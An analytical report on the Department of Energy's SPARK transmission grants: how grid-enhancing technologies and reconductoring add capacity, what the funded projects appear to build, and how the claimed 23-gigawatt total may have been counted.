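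Dynamic ratings are thus better at lowering costs than at serving constant new demand. If a cheap plant can send out more power on breezy days, that saves money even if it can't do so on other days. The savings depend on how congested the grid is. GridLab simulated a 30 percent increase in line ratings in the utility Indiana Michigan Power's area, after adding 650 megawatts of new load and 3,400 megawatts of new generation. It found savings of several million dollars a year, where the utility's own study had found almost none. The 30 percent increase is an optimistic assumption, twice what PPL reported, but the simulation shows how a study based on today's demand can miss savings that would appear as demand grows.

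### Steering power away from full lines

Power divides among all the available routes through a grid, and more of it flows where the impedance, the total opposition to alternating current, is lower. On a high-voltage line, impedance consists mostly of reactance. When one route reaches its limit, operators usually have to stop increasing the total flow, even if another route is using only half its capacity.

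For example, two 230-kilovolt lines might connect the same two substations, both strung with Drake conductor and rated at 361 megawatts. The northern line is 30 miles long and has a reactance of 24 ohms. The southern line is 60 miles long and has a reactance of 48 ohms, so it carries half as much power. When the northern line is full at 361 megawatts, the southern line carries about 180, for a total of about 541.

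A power flow controller on the northern line can add the equivalent of 12 ohms, bringing it to 36. The northern line's share then falls from 67 percent to 57 percent:

share = 48 / (36 + 48) ≈ 0.57

The northern line now reaches its limit when the two lines together carry about 632 megawatts, with 271 on the southern line. Together they can carry about 90 megawatts, or 17 percent, more than before, although neither line's rating has increased. With 24 added ohms, the power would divide evenly and the total could reach 722 megawatts.

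Modern controllers do this electronically by inserting a small voltage in series with the line, timed a quarter of a cycle away from the current. This has the same effect as adding reactance or, with the opposite timing, removing it. To imitate 12 ohms at 906 amperes, the device inserts about 10.9 kilovolts in each phase. Operators can change the setting within seconds, and on a crowded network they may want to remove reactance from an empty line to pull power toward it, instead of adding reactance to a full line to push power off it. Older equipment such as capacitors and special transformers can also redirect power, but it is usually bulkier and adjusts in coarser steps.

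The example leaves out the reserve that operators keep for failures. If these were the only two lines, losing one would put all 632 megawatts on the other, and no controller could make that safe on a line rated for 361. The gain is real where several other routes can share the load after a failure. It also disappears if all the neighboring lines are full at the same time, since a controller can only use existing spare capacity.

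FERC's Order 1920 of 2024 requires transmission owners to consider power flow control and dynamic ratings when they plan, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Slides from ESIG (2026) mention projects that use devices made by Smart Wires at Georgia Power and at PG&E in San Jose, where the added capacity is for data centers.

Within SPARK, EPRI leads a project that will test controllers alongside dynamic ratings. According to EconoTimes, the project covers the systems of two utilities, FirstEnergy and Salt River Project, and the funding requested from the department is about $20.9 million of a $41.7 million total. FirstEnergy plans to start its part of the test in early 2027, on a line between Butler and Karns City in Pennsylvania. It hasn't estimated how much capacity the equipment could add. That is reasonable for a test, but it means nobody outside the project can say how much of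 the 23 gigawatts depends on it.

### Switching a line off to carry more

Topology optimization redirects power by opening or closing circuit breakers that a utility already owns. This changes the grid's topology, or pattern of connections, and therefore the routes that power can take.

Suppose the northern line in the example has older, thinner wire and a rating of only 200 megawatts. It still has half the reactance of the southern line, so it takes two thirds of the power. It reaches its limit when the total is 300 megawatts, with just 100 on the southern line. If operators disconnect the northern line, the southern one can carry its full 361 megawatts, which is 20 percent more than the two lines could carry together.

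Few operators would accept that exact trade, because the customers at the far end would then depend on a single line. More often they split a substation in two by opening a breaker in the middle of it. Every line stays in service, but power that used to pass between the halves has to take a different route. This can still leave the grid with fewer alternatives when something fails, so engineers have to check each possible failure before operators open the breaker.

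Experienced operators have long known a few useful switching moves for their own areas, but software can search more widely. An area with 50 breakers that could each be open or closed has 2⁵⁰ possible arrangements, more than a quadrillion, which is too many for any program to test in full. The software typically uses a simplified model of the grid to find a few promising changes, then checks those with a detailed model that includes voltages and the loss of each major line. Operators get a short list of changes and can reverse any they make once the congestion has passed.

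Most of the equipment is already in place, so the cost is low, but the gain depends on each day's pattern of demand and generation. That may be why the available results are in dollars instead of megawatts. Slides from ESIG list $55.5 million in benefits from what appears to be the reconfiguration process at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and parts of the South. According to the slides, the grid operators ERCOT, in Texas, and SPP, in the central states, are setting up similar processes.

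### The Pitch Aeronautics and Ameren project

A SPARK project led by Pitch Aeronautics combines dynamic ratings with new wire. Pitch would put sensors along Ameren's network and use current and forecast weather to calculate the lines' safe limits, while Ameren replaces the conductors on two high-voltage segments. According to EconoTimes, the host utilities are Ameren Missouri, Ameren Illinois and Farmington Electric Utility System.

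Pitch is requesting $37.0 million, or 49 percent of the project's $75.6 million total, according to the department's list of selected applications. Ameren (2026) announced the selection on 28 October and describes the project as federally funded. Pitch's Idaho Power project was much smaller, costing $4 million for 35 sensors over three years, with $2.1 million of that from the department. This is about $114,000 per sensor, although the money also paid for the drone installation and software. The new wire probably explains much of the difference in cost between the two projects.

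The call encouraged this combination. Stanford's notice for possible applicants, *DOE Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring*, describes the call as seeking both physical gains from reconductoring and operational gains from other technologies. Pitch isn't a utility and requested less than the $50 million limit for Smart Grid awards, so it most likely applied in that category.

Combining new wire with dynamic ratings also makes engineering sense, because new wire helps most in hot, still weather, when dynamic ratings help least. In still air at 35 °C, a carbon-fiber-core conductor of Drake's diameter, running at 180 °C, could carry about 1,450 amperes, or 2.6 times as much as Drake at its 75 °C limit. At 10 °C with a light wind, it could carry about 1,840 amperes, only 1.75 times as much as Drake. Because the new wire runs so much hotter than the air, cooling the air from 35 °C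 to 25 °C raises its rating by only about 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for Drake. Sensors on the rewired segments would therefore be useful mainly for measuring wind.

Ameren expects the limits on those two segments to more than double in any weather. With a conductor like the one in this example, the limit would more than double on a hot day but not on a cool one, if the old and new wires were rated for the same weather. Ameren's estimate may differ because it is replacing wire thinner than Drake, or because it is comparing the new limits with a cautious fixed rating. The rest of its network would get only the sensors, so gains there would still vary with the weather.

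In a separate trial, Ameren (2026) said in March that it would install 30 clamp-on sensors from Heimdall Power on some of its most congested lines. It said the technology would complement the larger transmission lines under construction and help it learn where and when to build more. Shawn Schukar, who heads Ameren's transmission business, likewise said of the SPARK project in October that better use of existing lines does not remove the need for new ones.

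## The 31 projects and the methods they use

Ameren still sees a need for new lines, and at least one of the projects selected for SPARK funding appears to be a new line. Officials presented the program as a way to get more from the existing grid. That description fits most of the projects with public details, but it seems inconsistent with two of the largest grants.

### Nine documented projects

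The Department of Energy published a list of the applications it selected. The table combines details that news outlets took from that list with announcements by the department and the recipients. It covers nine of the 31 projects and about $1.03 billion, or 54 percent, of the federal money. All amounts are provisional, and "Unknown" marks a detail without a confirmed source.

| Recipient | States | Federal money, $ millions | Method | Claimed gain |
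|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Energy Office, with Xcel Energy | Colorado, Texas | 250 | Relocated connection at a higher voltage | More than triple; MW unknown |
| Oklahoma state agency | Oklahoma, probably Colorado | 250 | Probably a new line (Three Corners Connector) | Unknown |
| Indiana state agency | Indiana | Unknown (310 together with Ohio) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ohio state agency | Ohio | Unknown (310 together with Indiana) | Unknown | Unknown |
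| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | Alabama, North Carolina, Tennessee | 79.8 | New conductors and GETs | About 1,900 MW |
| PPL Electric Utilities | Pennsylvania | 71.5 | Reconductoring | Unknown |
| Pitch Aeronautics, with Ameren | Illinois, Missouri | 37.0 | New conductors and GETs | More than double on two segments; MW unknown |
| EPRI, with FirstEnergy and Salt River Project | Arizona, Pennsylvania | 20.9 | GETs | Unknown |
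| Entergy | Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi | 13.7 | GETs and substation upgrades | 25 percent target; MW unknown |

The nine projects in the table are mostly the larger ones. The other 22 would share about $870 million, an average of $39 million each, compared with $115 million for the nine. *Colorado to Receive $250 Million to Improve Transmission Links* (Wilson, 2026) reported that projects in Alabama and Mississippi, among others, aim to add capacity for data centers. The Alabama and Mississippi projects could be TVA's and Entergy's, which reach into those two states, or others not in the table.

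The Department of Energy should be able to fill in most of the unknown cells. In slides for a webinar on concept papers, it told applicants to give each line's conductor type, rating and length, the substations it connects, and values for before and after the project.

### Miles, money and capacity by method

Only two of the nine projects, TVA's and the one led by Pitch Aeronautics, clearly combine new conductors with GETs. PPL's project appears to use only new conductors. EPRI's uses only GETs, and Entergy's uses only GETs and substation work. These nine are too few, and too unusual in size, to show how common the combination is among all 31.

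GETs account for about 93 percent of the department's combined mileage, although a line that receives both new wire and sensors may be counted in both totals. Entergy's 1,125 miles are about 5 percent of the GETs mileage, and the roughly 155 miles that TVA and PPL plan to upgrade are about a tenth of the mileage for new wire.

The money is distributed very differently, because new wire costs much more per mile. Entergy's grant comes to about $12,000 of federal money per mile, TVA's to about $640,000 and PPL's to about $2.4 million. If the department paid Entergy's rate for all of the nearly 21,000 miles, GETs would cost about $256 million, or 13 percent of the federal money. This estimate is rough, because Entergy's grant also covers substation work and the cost of a power flow controller depends on the device, not the length of the line. But GETs would have to cost several times as much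 per mile to account for half of the federal money.

The department gives one capacity figure for both methods together, and TVA's project is the only one in the table with a claimed gain in megawatts. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States* (2026), TVA plans to upgrade about 125 miles of existing lines with advanced conductors and "grid-management technology". The project would cost $159.7 million, half of it federal money, and add about 1,900 megawatts.

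TVA has about 8 percent of the new-wire mileage and about 8 percent of the 23 gigawatts. If every mile of new wire added as much capacity as TVA's, 1,500 miles would provide 22.8 gigawatts, and almost none of the total would come from sensors and controls.

That calculation probably overstates the contribution of new wire, because the gain from reconductoring doesn't grow with a line's length. Replacing Drake, the conventional conductor in the earlier examples, with a carbon-fiber-core wire adds about 339 megawatts to a 230-kilovolt line, whether the line is 10 miles long or 30. A project's claimed gain per mile can therefore be far higher if it has many short lines than if it has a few long ones. TVA would need about six such 230-kilovolt lines, averaging about 21 miles each, to gain 1,900 megawatts. Its figure is probably the sum of the gains on several lines in three states, not the extra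 power that could flow from one place to another.

The department says that its support for TVA will add more than 4,300 megawatts, but about 2,500 of those come from the separate $250 million award it announced in October and don't count toward SPARK's 23 gigawatts. That award covers 84 projects in eight states, involving transmission lines and the smaller distribution lines that bring power from substations to customers. The 84 projects cost about $232,000 per megawatt, compared with $84,000 for TVA's SPARK project.

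### What the four state agencies will build

State agencies in Colorado, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma lead only four of the 31 projects, but Levy and Daly report that these four receive a total of $810 million, or 43 percent of the federal money. Their awards average about $200 million, compared with $40 million for the other 27. The difference comes largely from the Grid Innovation category, which had the largest awards. State agencies don't usually own transmission lines, so they need a utility or a developer to build the projects.

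In Colorado, that partner is Xcel Energy. BizWest's *Colorado picked for $250M to strengthen electric grid* (2026) says the Colorado Energy Office and Xcel Energy Services are working together to strengthen a transmission connection between Colorado and Texas. According to Wilson, the project will move the connection to the higher-capacity May Valley substation in southeastern Colorado, and higher-voltage wires will more than triple the amount of electricity it carries.

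This connection is unusual because it joins two separate grids. The contiguous United States has three main ones: a western grid that includes Colorado, an eastern grid, and one that covers most of Texas. The Texas Panhandle, where Xcel also serves customers, belongs to the eastern grid. All three grids use alternating current at 60 cycles per second, but their cycles don't line up, so an ordinary line between two of them would carry large, uncontrollable currents.

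Utilities solve this with converter stations. Their power electronics turn alternating current from one grid into direct current, which flows steadily in one direction, and then back into alternating current that matches the cycle of the other grid. Operators can set exactly how much power passes through and in which direction.

Xcel's existing converter station near Lamar has a capacity of about 210 megawatts. If the project more than triples that, the connection could carry over 630 megawatts, a gain of more than 420.

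Higher voltage explains part of the increase. If the voltage rises from 230 to 345 kilovolts, the same current carries 50 percent more power. Using two conductors per phase instead of one would double the current, and the two changes together would triple the power. But the wires can't deliver more power than the converters can handle, so the project also needs new or larger converters.

The cost supports the same conclusion. *Cash from feds will spark $1.2B electric transmission project in eastern Colorado* (Jaffe, 2026) gives the length as 28 miles, so the Colorado project costs about $43 million per mile. PPL's project costs at least $4.8 million per mile, and TVA's about $1.3 million. Even a new line of ordinary design would cost far less per mile than Colorado's, so most of the $1.2 billion probably pays for converters and other substation equipment.

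If the connection gains only slightly more than 420 megawatts, each megawatt will cost about $2.9 million, more than 30 times as much as TVA's. Cost per megawatt is an incomplete comparison, though, because the two projects serve different purposes. TVA's new wires let more power flow along particular lines inside one region, while Colorado's connection lets two grids share power. If a winter storm shuts down power plants on one side, plants on the other may still have power to spare. Governor Jared Polis said in a statement that Wilson quotes that sharing power with other regions would protect families and businesses in extreme weather.

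Colorado and Oklahoma each get $250 million, which leaves about $310 million for Indiana and Ohio together. Levy and Daly don't report each state's share of that sum, or what either state will build, where, or with which utilities. The Department of Energy's webinar slides said it expected Grid Innovation awards of $100 million to $250 million, which puts Colorado and Oklahoma at the maximum. If Indiana and Ohio are within that range, each gets between $100 million and about $210 million.

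Neither state is likely to have applied under Smart Grid, the other category open to state agencies. Awards there were limited to $50 million, so if one state had received one, the other would need at least $260 million to reach the combined total. That is above the maximum and more than Colorado or Oklahoma is getting.

Geography offers a weak clue about the two projects. The grid operators PJM and MISO each cover part of Indiana, and PJM also covers Ohio. An upgrade along their boundary would suit Grid Innovation, which favored work between planning regions.

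### The Three Corners Connector

Oklahoma's $250 million is probably for the Three Corners Connector. Grid United, a transmission developer, wants to build this high-voltage direct-current line, about 300 miles long, between Pueblo, Colorado, and the Oklahoma Panhandle. The line would join the western and eastern grids, as Xcel's connection does.

The line does not exist yet. The Department of Energy's *Transmission Siting and Economic Development Grants Program* describes it as a transmission project under development and lists grants, separate from SPARK funding, for places along its route. One provides $9.5 million for economic development and workforce training in southeastern Colorado, and another provides $50 million to a host community in Oklahoma.

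Direct current suits the project because connecting the two grids requires converters whatever the design. At Lamar, the equipment that converts alternating current to direct current is at the same site as the equipment that converts it back. Grid United would put them at opposite ends of the new line.

Distance is the other reason. On a long alternating-current line, reactance limits the power well before heat does. A 345-kilovolt line with a reactance of 0.6 ohm per mile has 180 ohms over 300 miles. Under the same 30-degree limit as in the earlier 150-mile example, it can carry

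P = (345² / 180) × sin 30° ≈ 331 megawatts

Reactance doesn't limit a steady direct current, so the power is simply voltage times current. If a line has one conductor at 525 kilovolts above ground voltage and another at 525 kilovolts below it, and each carries 2,000 amperes, then

P = 2 × 525 kilovolts × 2,000 amperes = 2,100 megawatts

minus some losses. These are typical values for modern equipment and not Grid United's specifications, but they explain why a developer would choose direct current for a line of this length.

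Three Corners is almost certainly one of the 31 projects, although news of its selection came two weeks after the department's announcement. Pattanaik reported it on 8 October, and Enerdata's *Three Corners Connector (US) secures potential federal support* (2026) cites the project's press release from the same day. By then the department had already assigned all $1.9 billion to the 31 projects, so it had no money left for another.

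Best (2026) wrote in *A big widening of this narrow electronic highway* on 25 September, the day after the announcement, that federal money would help two efforts in southeastern Colorado to share electricity with the eastern grid. One is Xcel's connection, and Three Corners matches the description of the other.

The eligibility rules suggest that Oklahoma's agency is the applicant. A private developer couldn't lead a Grid Innovation application. It might have applied under Grid Resilience as a transmission owner, but the department required projects in that program to expand the capacity of "existing transmission or sub-transmission". A state agency is therefore the most likely lead, and Colorado's agency has a different project. Levy and Daly also single out Colorado's and Oklahoma's projects as the ones that promise to improve regional grids.

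If that inference is right, Three Corners may get up to $250 million. If Grid United applied in another category, it would probably get no more than $100 million.

It is less clear whether the 23 gigawatts include the new Three Corners line, whose 2,100 megawatts would be about 9 percent of the total. The Department of Energy lists the miles of line that recipients will reconductor or rebuild and the miles that will get GETs, then says that "these efforts" will together make over 23 gigawatts available. Read literally, that excludes a new line. But the department may simply have added up the gains in all 31 applications.

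It is also unclear whether the 1,500 miles that the department says recipients will reconductor or rebuild include the 300 miles of Three Corners. If they do, only about 1,200 miles would be upgrades to existing lines.

### Whether all the projects use existing lines

When the Department of Energy announced the projects, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza, who heads its Office of Electricity, said they would work by "maximizing the capacity of existing lines". Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of getting more out of "the infrastructure we already have", according to the department.

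Five of the nine documented projects clearly match those descriptions: TVA's, PPL's, Pitch's, EPRI's and Entergy's. Together they would get about $223 million. Colorado and Oklahoma would get $500 million, more than a quarter of all the federal money, for projects that match less well or not at all.

Colorado's project is a borderline case. It enlarges an existing connection between the two grids, but a line that now ends at one substation has to reach another, so at least some of the 28 miles are probably new. Xcel may be able to build part of the route beside its existing lines. Even so, the project involves much more than hanging new wire on old towers, and the likely spending on converters makes existing lines a small part of it.

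Three Corners is a clearer exception. A 200-foot-wide strip of land 300 miles long covers about 7,300 acres. Grid United could run parts of the line along existing power lines or roads, but it would still need permission to use the land. The department's separate grants to communities along the route are a sign that the line will affect them in ways that new wire on old towers would not.

The department asked applicants to use existing rights of way, but it also gave priority to "large-scale, cross-regional transmission upgrades". These instructions conflict between the western and eastern grids, where there are few existing lines to upgrade and the connections can carry only a small amount of power compared with either grid. An applicant who wanted to add a lot of capacity there would probably have to build something new.

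The funding category descriptions allow for that. The department required work on existing transmission under Grid Resilience but did not repeat the word "existing" for Grid Innovation. It wanted Grid Innovation to focus on transmission that helps new large loads, such as data centers, develop.

The call's general wording was also loose. McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, summarized it as seeking projects that use "reconductoring or other infrastructure upgrades and/or other" advanced transmission technologies. Under that wording, an infrastructure upgrade could be enough without sensors or new conductors. The new Three Corners line wouldn't upgrade any existing line, but it could count as an upgrade because it would strengthen the weak connection between two grids.

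A new line is harder to reconcile with the department's emphasis on speed. Entergy can install sensors on towers it already owns, and PPL can replace wire one section at a time. Grid United needs land and permits before it can build, and it can't deliver power until the whole line and the converters at both ends are ready. SPARK allows about 48 months for all of this.

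## How the 23-gigawatt figure is reached

The Department of Energy does not appear to have published how it calculated the 23 gigawatts, so it is hard to tell whether a new line such as Three Corners counts toward the total. The figure is most likely the sum of the gains predicted for the 31 projects. This is an inference from the application rules, which required each applicant to predict the gain from its own project.

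### What the department has published

The Department of Energy wrote in its September release that the new wires and GETs will together "make over 23 gigawatts of additional electricity capacity available". Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza gave a rounder figure in the same release, "more than 20 gigawatts of additional grid capacity". The phrases differ slightly in meaning, because people in the industry often use "electricity capacity" for power plants, while "grid capacity" suggests wires.

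On its SPARK program page, the Department of Energy repeats the sentence about 23 gigawatts. It doesn't give a formula, list how much each project would add, or show how much of the gain would come from new wires and how much from grid-enhancing technologies (GETs).

The department should have the information it needs to break down the 23-gigawatt figure. The application rules from NETL, the department laboratory that helps run the program, required every applicant to supply a one-page summary and up to two slides for public release. Applicants also had to list their expected outcomes, such as the "percentage increase of capacity".

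### What applicants had to measure

In its funding notice, the Department of Energy required applicants in all three funding categories to provide before-and-after megawatt figures for transfer capability, not line ratings. Grid Innovation applicants also had to provide a modeled assessment of capacity and reliability across regions.

The department's benchmarks were less strict. A physical upgrade could meet the 50 percent benchmark by increasing "power-carrying or transfer capability", so a higher line rating might have been enough. Operational and digital measures had to meet their 25 percent benchmark through an increase in transfer capability. An applicant proposing new wire could therefore have quoted a line rating in one part of the application and a transfer capability in another.

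The notice also left applicants several choices that affect the result. The department didn't specify a season, an air temperature, a wind speed or which equipment failures to assume. It didn't say whether "before" meant today's grid or the grid with the utility's planned upgrades. It asked for "industry-standard" models, which narrows the choices, but two competent engineers could still get different results for the same line.

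In its slides for the March webinar, the Department of Energy asked that concept papers describe any improvement in "delivered power (MW) during critical hours". That figure would be more useful than an annual average, but applicants had to supply it only "if applicable".

Later guidance didn't settle these questions. NETL amended the notice on 2 April to change a webinar date, clarify TVA's eligibility and adjust some wording, but none of the changes concerned how capacity is measured. In its April webinar, the Department of Energy reminded applicants to include "baseline values and projected post-project values", presumably because some of the concept papers had left them out.

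### Four meanings of "additional capacity"

Suppose a line runs from a group of power plants to a substation, and a second line continues from there to a city. Each can carry 500 megawatts, and the utility upgrades both to 1,000. The plants have 600 megawatts to spare, and a company wants to build a 400-megawatt data center in the city. If we ignore equipment failures for now, the utility could describe the result in four ways.

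| Meaning of "additional capacity" | What the utility counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of increases in line ratings | 500 MW on each of two lines | 1,000 MW |
| Increase in transfer capability | Extra power that can travel from the plants to the city | 500 MW |
| New load or generation that can connect | The data center | 400 MW |
| New generation | New power plants | 0 MW |

All four numbers are correct, so a total that mixes them has no clear meaning.

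Transfer capability fits the application rules best, but it describes power moving between two places, and the department names no places for its 23 gigawatts. Howland (2026), in *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%*, reported in November on department-funded lines, including a 1.8-gigawatt line in Wyoming. Given the baseline, an engineer could check a claim like the one in that headline because it identifies the two sides, but could not check 23 gigawatts "available" across 26 states in the same way.

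The figure could also reflect new connections. The department listed serving data centers, factories and other fast-growing areas among the benefits an applicant could claim. It also invited applicants to quantify the megawatts "enabled" when a project lets stranded or underused power plants deliver more. The amount that connects can be smaller than the gain in transfer capability, as in the example, or larger. A developer might connect 800 megawatts of wind turbines behind 500 megawatts of new transfer capability and accept having to reduce their output on the windiest days.

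New generation is the only meaning of the 23-gigawatt figure that the program's rules practically exclude, yet news reports encouraged that reading. Levy and Daly's word "produce" was the clearest mistake. Enerdata's *US DOE announces USD5.25bn funding for grid projects* (2026) also has "unlock 23 GW of power" in its headline, although the text correctly refers to capacity made available to the grid. The headline of ABC News' *Energy Dept will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (2026) has a similar problem. Howland's September summary, that the projects will "add 23 GW in grid capacity", is closer to what the department announced.

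The department added to the confusion in its notice by saying it excluded wind and solar projects to ensure "near-term additions of dispatchable capacity", as if the program would add power plants. Elsewhere in the notice, it more accurately described the goal as gaining access to such plants.

### Why line ratings don't add up

In the example, the two lines' ratings rise by a total of 1,000 megawatts, but the city can receive only 500 more. Each extra megawatt has to pass through both lines, so adding the ratings counts it twice.

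A general formula covers this case and more complicated ones. If a line carries a share s of the power moving between two areas, it reaches its rating R when the total is R/s. The most that can move is therefore

T = the smallest value of R / s among all the lines

When two lines are in series, one after the other, each carries all the power, so s is 1 for both and T is the lower of the two ratings. T rises from 500 to 1,000 megawatts if the utility upgrades both lines, but stays at 500 if it upgrades only one. The utility could then truthfully report a 500-megawatt increase in the upgraded line's rating, even though no more power could reach the city.

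The ratings can be added together if power flows outward from the middle substation. With the plants there and a city at each end, the same two upgrades would deliver 500 more megawatts to each city, or 1,000 in total. Someone who knows only the ratings can't tell which arrangement applies.

Parallel lines, which connect the same two places side by side, cause a different problem. Suppose two identical lines can each carry 500 megawatts. Power divides equally between them, so s is 0.5 for both and

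T = 500 / 0.5 = 1,000 megawatts

The utility then replaces the wire on one line, which raises the line's rating to 1,000 megawatts. New wire of similar size barely changes a line's reactance, so the power still divides equally. The upgraded line could now support a total of 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 megawatts, but the old line still reaches its limit at a total of 1,000 megawatts, so transfer capability hasn't increased.

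To use the new wire, the utility has to redirect some of the flow. If a power flow controller doubles the old line's reactance, that line's share falls to one third and the new wire's rises to two thirds. Both lines then reach their limits at a total of 1,500 megawatts:

1,000 / (2/3) = 500 / (1/3) = 1,500

The controller doesn't raise either rating, but the 500 megawatts become available only after the utility installs it. If one applicant installed the wire and another the controller, each could claim the whole gain. The department therefore had a good reason to prefer applications that combined the two methods.

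Gains in transfer capability can't always be added together either. A city might import power from the west and the north through the same transformer, which has 600 megawatts to spare. One project raises imports from the west by 500 megawatts, and another raises imports from the north by 500, if the flow from the other direction stays the same. Each figure is correct on its own, but together the projects add only 600 megawatts.

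Most of the 31 projects are probably too far apart to interfere like this. But that distance also means the 23 gigawatts are at best a collection of local gains. A gain of 500 megawatts in Pennsylvania and another in Arizona are both useful where they are, but no one could use them to send 1,000 megawatts from one state to the other.

### Capacity that operators hold in reserve

Operators rarely load parallel lines to their combined limit because North American Electric Reliability Corporation standards require them to run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single major line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, meaning all the equipment minus one piece.

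In the parallel example, the rule limits operators to planning for 500 megawatts across the two 500-megawatt lines if there is no other route, because either line might have to carry everything if the other fails. Upgrading one line to 1,000 megawatts doesn't help, even with a power flow controller, since the upgraded line could be the one that fails. Upgrading both raises the secure limit to 1,000 megawatts, so a 1,000-megawatt increase in combined ratings adds 500 megawatts of usable transfer.

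The loss is proportionally smaller where more lines share the work. If a utility raises the ratings of n identical parallel lines by G megawatts each, then

increase in ratings = n × G
increase in secure transfer = (n − 1) × G

If four lines each gain 500 megawatts, their combined ratings rise by 2,000 megawatts, but secure transfer rises by 1,500. Emergency ratings allow somewhat more.

Utilities also set part of the secure limit aside. Before selling space on a path, they calculate

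available = total − existing commitments − margins

The margins cover forecast errors and emergency imports after a power plant fails. Suppose a path can carry 1,000 megawatts, customers have already reserved 700, and the utility keeps a margin of 10 percent. It can sell the remaining 200. If an upgrade raises the total to 1,500 megawatts, the margin grows to 150 and the utility can sell 650. The upgrade adds 500 megawatts, but new customers can buy only 450 of them.

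An applicant that followed normal engineering practice would have applied the N−1 rule when calculating transfer capability. It might still have reported the total instead of the amount available for sale, because the notice contained no instruction to subtract margins or commitments. If an applicant reported line ratings, its figure would not account for the N−1 rule, margins or commitments.

### Gains that depend on the weather

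The department's total counts megawatts from new wire and from sensors equally, although operators can't rely on them equally. With dynamic ratings, the limit of the 230-kilovolt Drake line in the earlier examples would be 202 megawatts above its catalog rating in a light breeze and 142 megawatts below it on a hot, still afternoon. The department's notice doesn't prevent an applicant from using either figure or an average.

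The 23-gigawatt total could hold up reasonably well on a summer afternoon if most of it comes from new wire, but much of any capacity that comes from dynamic ratings could be unavailable then. The department could resolve the uncertainty by stating how often the extra capacity would be available, as Elia did in Belgium.

### Checking the total against the projects

TVA's project would add about 1,900 megawatts and Colorado's at least about 420, and a direct-current line like Three Corners might carry 2,100. If all three count, they would supply about 4,400 megawatts, or 19 percent of the 23 gigawatts. The other 28 projects would then have to add an average of about 660 megawatts each.

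That average is high but possible. A 50 percent increase on a 230-kilovolt line with Drake conductor adds about 180 megawatts, so a typical project would need three or four such lines, or one or two at a higher voltage. The average would be high for a small trial like FirstEnergy's, so some of the undocumented projects are probably counted at well over 1,000 megawatts.

Estimating from the mileage gives a very different result. If every line in the program were 30 miles long, operated at 230 kilovolts and used Drake conductor, the 1,500 miles of new wire would amount to 50 lines, and the nearly 21,000 miles of line with GETs to about 700.

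| Assumed gain in ratings | New wire | GETs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's benchmarks (50% and 25%) | 9 GW | 63 GW | 72 GW |
| 50% for new wire, PPL's 15% for GETs | 9 GW | 38 GW | 47 GW |

Both sums are at least twice the department's total. For the total to be 23 gigawatts, the lines with GETs would have to gain only about 20 megawatts each, or less than 6 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed lines, and many of the real lines may be longer or have a lower voltage. Some GETs, such as software that suggests switching moves, don't raise ratings. Even so, the result suggests the department did not simply add up benchmark-sized rating increases on every mile. A total based on transfer capability would be lower, because it leaves out gains that a neighboring line or a possible failure would block.

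In an older tally headed "Transmission added, Gigawatts enabled", the Department of Energy credited its Grid Deployment Office, which ran GRIP until December 2025, with at least 4,375 miles of new and upgraded lines and more than 67 gigawatts of grid capacity, or about 15.3 megawatts per mile. SPARK's 23 gigawatts over 1,500 miles of new wire also come to 15.3 megawatts per mile, and TVA's project comes to 15.2.

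The match is more likely to be a coincidence than a sign that officials used a standard figure per mile. The inputs are rounded, the older tally includes entirely new lines, and the department had applicants' own estimates to work with. A fixed gain per mile would also make little engineering sense. If officials did use one, GETs would have added nothing to the total.

### Comparison with the 2024 selections

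The department announced its 2024 GRIP selections in two batches. The August batch included eight projects with nearly 13 gigawatts of capacity, according to ENR's *Feds Award $2.2B in Grants for Transmission Line, Storage Projects*. The October batch included 38 projects, which the department expected to increase transmission capacity by more than 7.5 gigawatts, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. The table's total cost for the August projects comes from the American Public Power Association.

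| Selections | Federal money | Total cost | Claimed capacity | Total cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $2.2 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly 13 GW | About $770,000 |
| October 2024 | Nearly $2 billion | Over $4.2 billion | More than 7.5 GW | About $560,000 |
| SPARK, September 2026 | $1.9 billion | $5.25 billion | Over 23 GW | About $230,000 |

SPARK's claimed capacity is larger than that of both 2024 batches combined, with less than half the federal money. At August's cost per megawatt, SPARK's $5.25 billion would pay for only about 7 gigawatts.

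Cheaper methods could account for the difference. The August projects included more than 600 miles of new lines and upgrades to 400 miles of existing ones. SPARK is mostly for existing lines, where the utility already has the land and usually the towers. Many GETs cost "a fraction of the cost of traditional upgrades", according to an Energy Systems Integration Group report quoted by EUCI, a training company for the power industry.

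If some of SPARK's capacity costs as much per megawatt as the August projects, about 18 of the 23 gigawatts would have to cost as little as TVA's mix of new wire and GETs, at $84,000 per megawatt, for the arithmetic to work. That isn't impossible, but TVA's price is low partly because its 1,900 megawatts are probably a sum over several lines. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from cheaper equipment and how much from more generous counting. It also doesn't show the contribution of GETs, because the 2024 selections already included them. Georgia Power's $160 million in the October batch, for example, was for dynamic ratings, other GETs and reconductoring.

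The projects' purposes also explain some of the gap. In October 2024 the department chose projects to bury power lines, reroute power during storms and process connection requests faster. Its August selections included microgrids for four tribes in California and a battery in Maine. These can be worthwhile without adding much transmission capacity, so they raise a batch's cost per megawatt. SPARK had a narrower purpose and required every applicant to show an increase in transfer capability.

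The department's way of counting in 2024 makes the gap harder to interpret. The August total of nearly 13 gigawatts included 4,800 megawatts from a New England project, and ENR describes that amount as offshore wind power that the upgraded grid could accept. The largest grant in the batch went to the North Plains Connector, a new 3,000-megawatt line between Montana and North Dakota. If the total also includes that line's full capacity, the department combined the amount of generation the grid could accept with the amount of power a line could carry. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm compared the sum to about six and a half Hoover Dams "of power", although transmission lines carry power rather than generate it.

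Leaving out the offshore wind would reduce August's total to about 8 gigawatts and make SPARK look even cheaper by comparison, so generous counting in 2024 doesn't explain SPARK's advantage. The 2024 total does show that the department has been willing to mix measures. It could have done so again in 2026 by including the data centers and factories that upgraded lines might serve.

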